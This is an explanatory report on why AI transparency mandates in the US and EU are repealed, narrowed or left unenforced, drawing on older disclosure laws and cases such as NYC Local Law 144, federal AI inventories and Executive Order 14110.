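# Why AI transparency mandates get rolled back and which ones survive

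## What an AI transparency mandate is and how one can be undone

An AI transparency mandate is a legal duty to disclose specified information about an algorithmic system to the public, a customer, an affected person or a regulator. The systems range from software that ranks job applicants to the largest language models. Since about 2020, governments in the United States and the European Union have adopted many such mandates, then repealed, narrowed or postponed a good number of them. Companies have challenged others in court.

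Some scholars define the category more broadly. *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (Sloane and Wüllhorst, 2025) covers 129 AI regulations from Europe, the United States and Canada, nine in ten of them American and more than half either not yet law or inactive. Of the 157 transparency requirements it identifies, 35% are risk assessments, 27% disclosures (mostly notices that AI is in use), 16% audits, 13% inventories of systems, 8% provisions for human intervention and 1% red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Several of these involve disclosure only incidentally. A company can assess its own software without telling anyone the result, so an assessment or audit is a transparency mandate only where the law requires someone to hand over the findings.

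Each mandate sets who must disclose what, to whom, and when. The duty may fall on the developer of a system or on whoever uses it. In legislative documents on labeling AI content, *AI Watermarking* (2026) found 26 that put the duty on users of a model and 14 that put it on the model's provider. Timing varies even within one law. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model, send a state office a summary of certain risk assessments every three months by default, and give notice of a critical safety incident within 15 days.

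Laws on frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually determine whom they cover by the number of operations used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion fragments, this gives 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of California's threshold. The research group Epoch AI's estimate is the same. The EU uses lower thresholds, 10^23 for general-purpose models and 10^25 for a stricter tier, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

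Computation is only a proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. The computation figures also come from developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical means of checking them in any of the three jurisdictions it compared.

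### The main kinds of mandate

A hypothetical company sells a hospital a program that monitors patients for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Every fifteen minutes, the program turns each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a score, and it pages a nurse if the score is above a set threshold. It catches 70 of every 100 cases, and four out of five pages are false alarms. The company built the program using records from three city hospitals that treated almost no pregnant women.

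A duty to publish would require the company to post a model card on its website. A model card is a short structured document stating what a model is for, what data its makers built it on, how they tested it and where it fails. A journalist or a rival could find the 70% figure there, but not how the alert performs in this hospital, because the card describes the product in general.

The hospital, as the customer, needs more technical information, which might include every input to the score, test results by age, sex and race, and instructions for checking whether accuracy is slipping. A careful hospital would notice that the data left out pregnant women and switch the alert off in its maternity ward. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires this kind of information for high-risk systems, which carry the Act's heaviest duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes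 the aim as letting users, regulators and auditors understand a system's capabilities, limitations and decision-making logic. A 2023 US rule on health software also required disclosures to customers.

The patient would get much less information, only a notice that software played a part in the care and perhaps a reason, such as falling blood pressure. The patient would not learn from the notice that most pages are false alarms. According to the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the purpose of such disclosure is to enable people to challenge outcomes. State AI laws tend to require it for consequential decisions, meaning those about matters such as a job, loan, home, insurance or health care.

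Suppose the program also drafts messages to patients' families. A labeling duty would add a visible line, or a hidden mark that other software can read, showing that a machine wrote the text. The label would not show whether the alert works. In the EU AI Act, Article 50(1) covers notice to people who interact with an AI system, and Article 50(2) separately covers machine-readable marking of synthetic content. When software acts on its own, it is harder to identify who should receive notice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that when an AI agent sends an email for its user, the recipient may not know that an AI system is involved.

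Reports to regulators can include information that a company would never put on a website. If an update silenced the sepsis alert for nine hours, the company might have to file an incident report, which notifies a government body of a defined safety event within a set time. The public might never see that report. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law and will publish only anonymized annual summaries.

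Lawmakers and scholars differ over which recipient of disclosure matters most. Söderlund, in a doctoral thesis at Lund University, argues that disclosure to individuals remains relevant but that enforcing EU technology law depends on disclosure aimed at oversight. By contrast, every American state measure that *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) reviewed emphasized disclosure to users, even when it also required other disclosures. The sepsis alert supports Söderlund's argument, because a regulator with reports from forty hospitals can discover a false-alarm rate that no single patient could.

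### Legal forms and who can undo them

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) defines an executive order as a written instrument by which a US President issues directives to shape policy. The next President can generally amend or repeal it with a signature. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) illustrates this with a disclosure duty. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to notify their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. The 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report large training runs could be undone in the same way, and it has since been revoked.

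A federal agency makes rules under powers that Congress has given it, following steps set by the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. It must follow the same steps to repeal a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the agency must also give reasons for the change, address earlier factual findings that contradict the new policy and consider people who relied on the old one. A court can strike down a repeal that doesn't meet these requirements. Congress can overturn a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act by passing a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a later law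 authorizes it.

An agency may skip the comment stage for "good cause", which courts have read as essentially an emergency exception. It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and take comments afterwards. In *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue that the administration has stretched this and other exceptions well beyond their historical use. They cite a Union of Concerned Scientists count in which about 31% of final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 had not gone through notice and comment. Their examples are mostly environmental, but the same procedure applies to rules about software.

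A state statute must pass both chambers of the legislature and ordinarily needs the governor's signature. For SB 53, that process ran from January 7 to September 29, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Repealing the law would require another statute. State agencies have little say. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's Department of Technology may recommend a new definition of "frontier model", but only the Legislature can adopt it. Congress and the courts could also undo the law from outside the state.

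An EU regulation binds companies in every member state without further national legislation. The European Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree. Amendments go through the same process. The AI Act allows a lighter procedure for some details, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission can update the computation threshold without full approval by Parliament.

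A voluntary code is not a mandate, though it may accompany one. For example, companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A company can abandon a purely voluntary promise at any time, without a legislative vote. California's lawmakers gave a related reason for SB 53. The major developers already published safety frameworks (accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks), but the lawmakers wrote in the statute's findings that reporting across the industry was inconsistent and insufficient.

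### Routes of rollback

Rollback is any official act that removes, narrows, postpones or overrides a mandate that is already law, or stops its enforcement. A bill that fails in committee does not count. If the law required the sepsis company to give every customer thirty facts about its alert, that duty could be rolled back in seven ways.

| Route | What happens | The sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
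| Revocation | The holder of an office cancels an order by issuing another | A new President withdraws an order that imposed the duty on suppliers to federal hospitals |
| Repeal by new rule | The agency adopts a second rule that deletes the first | The list of thirty facts disappears after a round of public comments |
| Narrowing | The duty stays but covers fewer companies, systems or facts | The company must still state the alert's purpose, but not its test results |
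| Postponement | The text stays and the date moves | The company gets two more years |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law | Congress bars states from regulating hospital software |
| Court order | A judge suspends the duty or strikes it down | A judge finds that the duty forces the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment |
| Non-enforcement | Text and dates stay, and nobody brings a case | The agency stops checking whether hospitals receive the facts |

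Federal preemption can set either a floor, which allows stricter state rules, or a ceiling, which does not. States can preempt city rules in much the same way, and SB 53 displaces some local rules on frontier developers.

Federal courts treat suspending a rule as equivalent to amending or repealing it, so an agency normally has to take public comments before postponing one. One exception is section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency postpone a rule's effective date without taking comments while a lawsuit over the rule is pending. The Congressional Research Service reports that district courts have generally limited this power to rules that have not yet taken effect.

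The other way is an interim final rule. Hart-Curran and Kranz follow a case in which the Environmental Protection Agency used one, in July 2025, to extend deadlines in a 2024 rule on iron and steel plants. Challengers sued that month. In December the agency replaced the interim rule with a final one, and in July 2026 the appeals court dismissed the original suit as moot because it "could provide no meaningful relief". The plants had the extra time throughout the litigation, and the court never decided whether the agency had good cause to grant it without first taking public comment.

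Non-enforcement is even harder to contest because it leaves no new text to challenge. Congress can block enforcement of a rule by forbidding an agency to spend money on it. An agency can also choose not to bring cases, and US courts seldom review that choice.

### Four questions about survival

A mandate survives if it remains in force. It can survive and still achieve nothing, so four questions apply to each mandate: is it in force, has its compliance date arrived, do companies obey it, and does anyone use the information?

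A rule's effective date is the day it becomes law, and its compliance date is the day by which companies must act. The two may be a year or more apart. Until the compliance date, the rule would not require the sepsis company to do anything, and a government that wanted to spare the company could postpone that date without changing the effective date.

Compliance with a transparency mandate depends on whether a company publishes anything and whether what it publishes is true. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine both questions for training data laws in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their datasets, does not assign enforcement to a specific agency. It would likely be enforced through the state's unfair competition law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas fines for breaching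 Article 50 of the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Full disclosure may also give evidence to people who want to sue the developer over copyright or privacy, so withholding the information can cost less than publishing it. If a developer does publish a summary, outsiders with access only to the finished model can hardly check whether it is accurate.

A disclosure law is useful only if it requires the information people need. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book needs a way to search the dataset. AB 2013 gives her only a statement about whether the datasets include any protected material, which Shen and colleagues consider too vague to help. They also doubt that ordinary consumers could absorb fuller disclosures, and would rather equip journalists, academics and nonprofits to interpret them. Even a reader who understands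 a disclosure needs an alternative product to act on it. If the sepsis alert is the only one that works with the hospital's record system, the hospital may renew the contract even if it dislikes what it learns from the thirty facts.

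## What older disclosure laws show about survival

Since the 1930s, US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to publish their finances, and since the 1980s it has required factories to report their toxic releases. But a newer requirement to report who owns a company lasted about fifteen months for most of the companies it covered, and a rule on climate disclosure never took effect.

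In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) give the fullest general account of why some of these duties last. They studied eighteen policies, fifteen American and three international, including nutrition labels, mortgage lending reports and restaurant hygiene grades. The sample is small, given that they counted 133 such policies adopted by the US federal government alone between 1996 and 2005, a figure cited in The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*.

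### How disclosure changes behavior

Fung and colleagues use the term "targeted transparency" for laws that compel an organization, usually a company, to publish specific facts for a specific aim, such as reducing injuries or pollution. Freedom-of-information laws are different because they open the government's own records for any purpose. According to *Targeting Transparency*, by Weil, Graham and Fung, governments increasingly use targeted transparency where rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

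Restaurants in Los Angeles display a hygiene grade in the window, where diners can see it while choosing where to eat. If enough diners avoid a restaurant with a poor grade, the owner loses money, works out why and cleans the kitchen. The scheme would fail if diners had to look up the grade in a county office or couldn't understand it, or if the owner never connected the lost business with the grade.

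Fung and colleagues found that disclosure works only when both the organizations that disclose information and the people who use it build it into decisions they already make. The color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did not meet this condition. They gave people a threat level but no guidance on how to respond, and many people came to ignore them.

### Why disclosure duties tend to weaken

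Fung and colleagues concluded that disclosure systems are more likely to weaken over time than to improve. Their chapter *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* traces this to an imbalance that the political scientist James Q. Wilson described. Disclosure concentrates costs on a few companies and spreads benefits across many people. A food manufacturer has to test its products, print labels and perhaps lose sales, so it has a reason to hire a lobbyist. Each shopper gets only a slightly better basket of groceries, which isn't enough reason to hire one.

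Timing makes the imbalance worse. Legislators usually adopt disclosure laws after a disaster or scandal, when public attention briefly outweighs the companies' influence. The chemical disaster at Bhopal in India led to toxics reporting in the United States, and the collapse of Enron led to stricter financial reporting. Companies still bear the costs after attention fades. The first version of such a law is often a poor compromise, too. In the toxics reporting law, Congress let factories estimate their releases by methods they could change without notice, and did not require them to assess how dangerous the releases were.

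According to the chapter, two developments can correct the imbalance: some of the companies may come to want disclosure, and users may organize. Some food manufacturers supported federal nutrition labels partly because the alternative was a different label for each state, and companies that had already cut their use of toxic chemicals pushed to extend reporting to industries the original law had exempted. Community groups used mortgage lending reports to expose banks that discriminated against minority neighborhoods and to negotiate better access to credit, and later defended the reports. Policies have the best prospects when they have both kinds of support and tend to erode when they have neither.

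The mortgage groups gained much of their influence from the data, and according to the paper, companies seldom see any advantage in disclosure until a system is running or looks inevitable. Support may therefore be a result of a disclosure law's survival as much as a cause of it. If so, a new duty is most vulnerable in its first years, before anyone depends on it.

The study also sets a higher standard than survival, calling a disclosure system sustainable if it improves in scope, accuracy and use. A duty can remain in force for decades without improving in these ways. Since 1959, US labor unions have had to report their finances so that members can spot corruption. Until 2000, a member who wanted a report had to visit a government office or pay for copies of a form that typically ran well over a hundred pages. Few members asked for anything better. The duty survived anyway, and in 2003 the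 Labor Department expanded it with support from nonunion businesses rather than from the members it was meant to help.

### Toxics reporting: cut by an agency, restored by Congress

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the chemicals that US industrial facilities release, recycle, burn or treat. A facility normally files a detailed report, Form R, for each chemical. If the quantities are small enough, it may instead file Form A, a short certification that names the chemical but gives no amounts.

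The Environmental Protection Agency revised the reporting requirements on December 22, 2006, during George W. Bush's presidency, according to EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*. The change allowed many more facilities to use the short form. ALL4's *U.S. EPA Rescinds the TRI Burden Reduction Rule* gives the new annual limits for most chemicals as 2,000 pounds released and 5,000 pounds released, recycled, burned and treated in total. People living beside a plant that released 1,900 pounds of a solvent could still learn that the plant handled it, but not how much was released.

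Congress reversed the 2006 rule on March 11, 2009, through a provision in a large spending act. Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* names the provision's author as Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey who had long campaigned for stricter chemical regulation. The provision voided the rule and barred the agency from spending money to implement it, then or later. The agency restored the old thresholds on April 27. EPA (2009) explained that it took no public comments because it was only carrying out an instruction from Congress. Facilities had to use the restored thresholds in the reports due that July, and the inventory is still running.

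This history partly supports the theory. Toxics reporting was about twenty years old in 2006 and environmental groups supported it, and Fung and colleagues expected that politicians like Lautenberg would sometimes act for scattered users. But those groups did not stop the rule in 2006. It remained in place after Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress in January 2007, and lasted until Barack Obama had replaced Bush. The change of president explains when reporting was restored better than the users' strength does.

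### The SEC's climate rule: stopped before it started

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, approved its climate disclosure rule 3–2 on March 6, 2024. The rule would have required almost every public company to describe climate risks likely to affect its business materially and to report severe weather costs above certain thresholds. It would also have required larger companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they bought, if those figures mattered to investors.

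Opponents of the SEC's climate disclosure rule sued at once, and on April 4, 2024, the SEC suspended the rule pending a court decision that never came. After Donald Trump returned to office, the SEC voted on March 27, 2025, to stop defending the rule. In September 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold and said the agency had to decide whether to rescind the rule or defend it. The SEC proposed rescission on May 29, 2026, and took comments until August 3. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) records this sequence. No company has ever had to file a report under the rule.

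The SEC's legal argument could have a longer effect than the rescission itself. The Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 items that a company must disclose when it offers shares to the public, and lets the SEC add others "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". In 2024 the SEC relied partly on that clause to adopt its climate disclosure rule. Dewey (2026) explains in *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* that the SEC now reads the clause much more narrowly, arguing that any addition must be comparable to the items already on the list. If the SEC had rescinded the rule only because of cost, a later Commission could weigh the costs again and restore it. But if the courts accept that the SEC never had the power to adopt the rule, only Congress could bring it back.

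The SEC also argues that the rule is unnecessary because investors already ask for climate information and companies supply it voluntarily. The agency thus used existing practice as a reason to abolish a disclosure duty, although that practice might seem to protect the duty by making compliance cheaper.

The rule did have organized users. *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that pension managers had told the SEC the information was valuable and not always available elsewhere. Pension funds are among the investors whom Fung and colleagues credit with strengthening ordinary financial disclosure. But this time investors had no existing reports to defend. Public officials who manage money were also divided. *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* (West Kentucky Star) reported that a coalition of state financial officers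 welcomed the rescission, which by one estimate would save companies more than $7.9 billion.

### Company ownership: a statute emptied by exemption

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them. The information went into a closed database for law enforcement and other authorized users, who wanted to trace money through shell companies. Reporting began in January 2024.

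In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim final rule exempting all US companies and US owners from beneficial ownership reporting. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury also said it would delete what Americans had already filed (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Deletion would make the rollback harder to reverse, because a future government would have to collect millions of reports again to restore the database.

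The Act is still law. A federal judge in Alabama held it unconstitutional in 2024, but an appeals court unanimously reversed that ruling in December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *CTA Update*. The Treasury relied on a clause in the Act that lets it exempt further kinds of company. Thomson Reuters' *Domestic Entities Off the Hook for Beneficial Ownership Reporting Under Final Rule* reports that the Treasury describes this authority as "broad". The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for ownership reporting, points out that the Attorney General and the Department of Homeland Security must agree that reports from the exempted companies would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to law enforcement.

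Twenty state attorneys general and the District of Columbia's attorney general sued in federal court in Oregon in late October 2026. They argue that the Treasury has rewritten the Act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and they want the court to stop it from deleting records. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it is unclear whether the Treasury has already begun doing so. US companies remain exempt while the case proceeds.

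Opponents of the Act have continued to challenge it despite the exemption. In April 2026 a House committee narrowly approved a bill to write the exemption into law, and in May more than 90 trade associations backed Supreme Court review of the Act, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Opponents have good reason to continue, because a later Treasury could withdraw the exemption by issuing another rule.

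Wilson's imbalance does not explain this case well. Millions of small businesses each had to file a fairly short form, while the main users of the reports were a small group of investigators and prosecutors. In theory, the users should have been better organized. But federal investigators could hardly sue the administration that ended the reporting, because they work for it. State attorneys general were able to sue, and they did.

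The theory also does not explain the speed of the change. Fung and colleagues expected unsupported duties to weaken gradually through neglect, but the Treasury removed this one in a single step, little more than a year after reporting began.

### European sustainability reporting: narrowed by its own legislature

A 2022 EU directive required large companies, and many smaller listed ones, to report on their environmental and social effects. It would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to scale it back, arguing that the burden was hurting European competitiveness. Parliament and the Council first postponed the duty by two years for companies that had not yet begun to report. In December 2025 they agreed to keep it only for companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, and the change became law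 in early 2026.

The same institutions that adopted the directive cut it back three years later through the ordinary legislative procedure. This happened without an agency interpreting an exemption broadly or a new president taking office. Requiring a legislative vote to change a disclosure duty therefore protects it only as long as the legislature wants to keep it.

### Candidate explanations for durability

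Four cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations, especially since a change of government accompanied all three American reversals. Each explanation below is therefore a hypothesis, and the older cases provide initial evidence for or against it.

1. Legal form. A duty should last longer if more people must agree to undo it, so a statute should outlast an agency rule. The ownership case suggests a refinement: a statute protects a duty only as far as it fixes the details itself, and a wide power to exempt can leave the agency in control.

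2. Organized users. Groups that rely on the information may defend it in the legislature or in court. They are likely to be more effective if they already use the data and do not answer to the government that wants to cut it.

3. Cost. Expensive duties provoke opposition, particularly from companies that can easily organize. A low cost per company is not enough, though, if millions of small businesses have to pay it and politicians can present repeal as relief for all of them.

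4. Overlap with existing practice. Companies have little reason to fight a rule that asks for what they already publish, and may even welcome one that replaces several conflicting rules. The danger is the SEC's argument that voluntary disclosure makes the rule unnecessary.

5. Enforcement. Penalties make disclosures more reliable, which should win users, but they also give companies more reason to seek repeal. A duty that nobody enforces might survive simply because it bothers nobody. Union reporting lasted for decades with little use, so a long life is weak evidence that a duty works.

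6. Political authorship. A duty that one party adopts alone is an obvious target when the other takes power, as the SEC's three-to-two vote illustrates. Support from both parties ought to help. Yet the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison sues to block Trump Administration’s gift to fraudsters* (2026) describes the Corporate Transparency Act as bipartisan, and that did not stop the Treasury from exempting every American company.

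## The first AI disclosure duties and the revoked federal order, 2020–2025

In late 2021, New York City adopted a law that makes employers publish bias audits of the software they use to choose among job applicants. Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and is still in force, but few employers have published audits. Federal agencies have published lists of their own AI systems under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. But a federal requirement that AI developers report their largest training runs ended on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden ordered it.

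### What New York City requires of employers

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score résumés. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer doesn't have to provide one.

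The auditor works out what share of each sex, racial and ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The result is the group's impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that screens résumés. It selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore:

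43.6% ÷ 51.7% = 0.84

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In another example from the city's notice, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" produces a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants. An employer could post that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. But other discrimination laws would still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the posted figure in a lawsuit.

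The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the résumé example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American women, who are 17 of about 2,570 applicants, so the auditor could omit it. The exception has a good statistical reason, since selecting one more of those 17 women would have raised the ratio to 0.90, but it also means the audits provide the least information about the smallest groups.

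Applicants who don't state their sex or race can distort the results more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate the calculation with a job for which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, giving women a ratio of 0.8. If another 20 women had applied, left the question blank and not advanced, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. The researchers found that missing data could often hide ratios below 0.8 in employers' published audits.

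### How employers can stay outside the law

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rule, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Two companies can therefore buy the same résumé scorer and have different obligations. If one gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, the law applies. If the other weighs them equally and never lets the score overrule the interviewer, it doesn't have to audit the tool or notify applicants. Applicants cannot find out which formula a company uses.

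Before any employer had to comply, the city adopted this definition, which arguably narrowed the mandate, and postponed the start date twice while writing the rule. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had influenced the definition.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested which disclosures a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for disclosures by 391 employers, which the researchers had drawn at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total. Of the 267 employers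 then advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the rule does not cover. The students did not submit applications, so they would also have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools for New York jobs.

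Employers also have reason to publish only favorable results. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that figure. Some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, based on a fine of $1,500 a day, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result may therefore decide that it is cheaper not to publish the audit.

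Later searches found more audits, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers or auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, so no one could see whether a tool had improved. Few job seekers could search this extensively before deciding where to apply, so the law provides little of the usable information that Fung and colleagues consider essential to disclosure.

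### Enforcement that depends on complaints

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. Its commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that it had received few complaints about the law. According to the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

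A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her résumé, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. Complaining was also difficult. The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer.

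The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, where the department had found one problem. The department had taken the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had already published audits, so the review did not examine any company that had published nothing.

Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly and to monitor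 whether companies renew their audits every year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller's auditors had identified.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. Its detailed advice is mainly about pricing and subscriptions. For hiring tools, it recommends only that companies inventory them.

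Local Law 144 fits the hypothesis that a weakly enforced duty can last because it bothers nobody. An employer that dislikes the law can avoid it by changing how it weighs a score, or ignore it by publishing nothing. Either option costs much less than campaigning for repeal. That could change if Levine's department starts investigating employers that have posted no audit.

### Federal agencies' lists of their own AI

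On December 3, 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which required federal agencies to publish annual inventories of their AI uses, leaving out classified and sensitive ones. Two years later, Congress required the inventories by statute in the Advancing American AI Act, which it attached to the annual defense bill. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, had sponsored the original proposal.

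Biden kept Trump's 2020 order and added to it. His Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for annual inventories, and in March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum with more detailed rules. Trump's second administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 but kept the inventories.

OMB published the newest inventory of federal AI uses on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only about half of them (1,818) had reached a pilot or full use, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

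The increase doesn't necessarily mean that federal use of AI doubled in a year. NASA listed 425 uses, about 23 times as many as the year before, and accounted for more than a fifth of the government-wide increase. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the growth probably reflected better reporting, new uses and NASA's contribution. More agencies now take part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that eleven small agencies submitted an inventory in 2025, up from none in 2023.

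The largest gap concerns "high-impact" uses, which are those that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must label these uses and take extra precautions, such as testing before deployment. Each agency applies the label itself, and FedScoop reports that the results vary substantially. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification at that agency, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). This resembles the problem with Local Law 144, because the organization that makes the disclosure also decides whether the stricter rules apply to it.

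Some inventory entries were already incomplete in December 2023, when GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to add required information to their inventories or correct it. Even so, the United States discloses more than most governments. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions and found that fewer than one in five require disclosure of the algorithmic systems their governments use.

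An inventory is little help to someone who wants to know whether AI was used in her own case. A veteran might find a claims-sorting program in the Department of Veterans Affairs' list without learning whether it had handled her claim. The 2024 memorandum would have helped, because it required agencies to notify people affected by certain systems and, in some cases, to let them opt out. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that the 2025 memorandum dropped both requirements. It kept human oversight and the right to appeal, but people may not think to appeal if nobody has told them an AI system was involved.

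### Executive Order 14110 and the largest training runs

Most of Executive Order 14110 consisted of instructions to federal agencies, but it also told the Commerce Department to collect information from private companies. Developers of the most powerful models had to report:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from theft and sabotage
- who held each model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run a copy
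- how they secured those weights
- the results of red-team tests, including tests for dangerous uses such as making biological weapons

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California later wrote into SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report their location and capacity. All this went to the government, and the order gave the public no access to it.

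A President needs authority from Congress to impose such duties on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry to meet defense needs. One section allows the government to demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries that supply the military. In January 2024, the White House announced that the department had used these powers to compel reports from AI developers.

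In September 2024, the department proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A company would have to say whether it planned to train a model above the threshold, or acquire a large enough cluster, within the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department expected the rule to cover at most about 15 companies. The comment period closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the department never issued a final rule.

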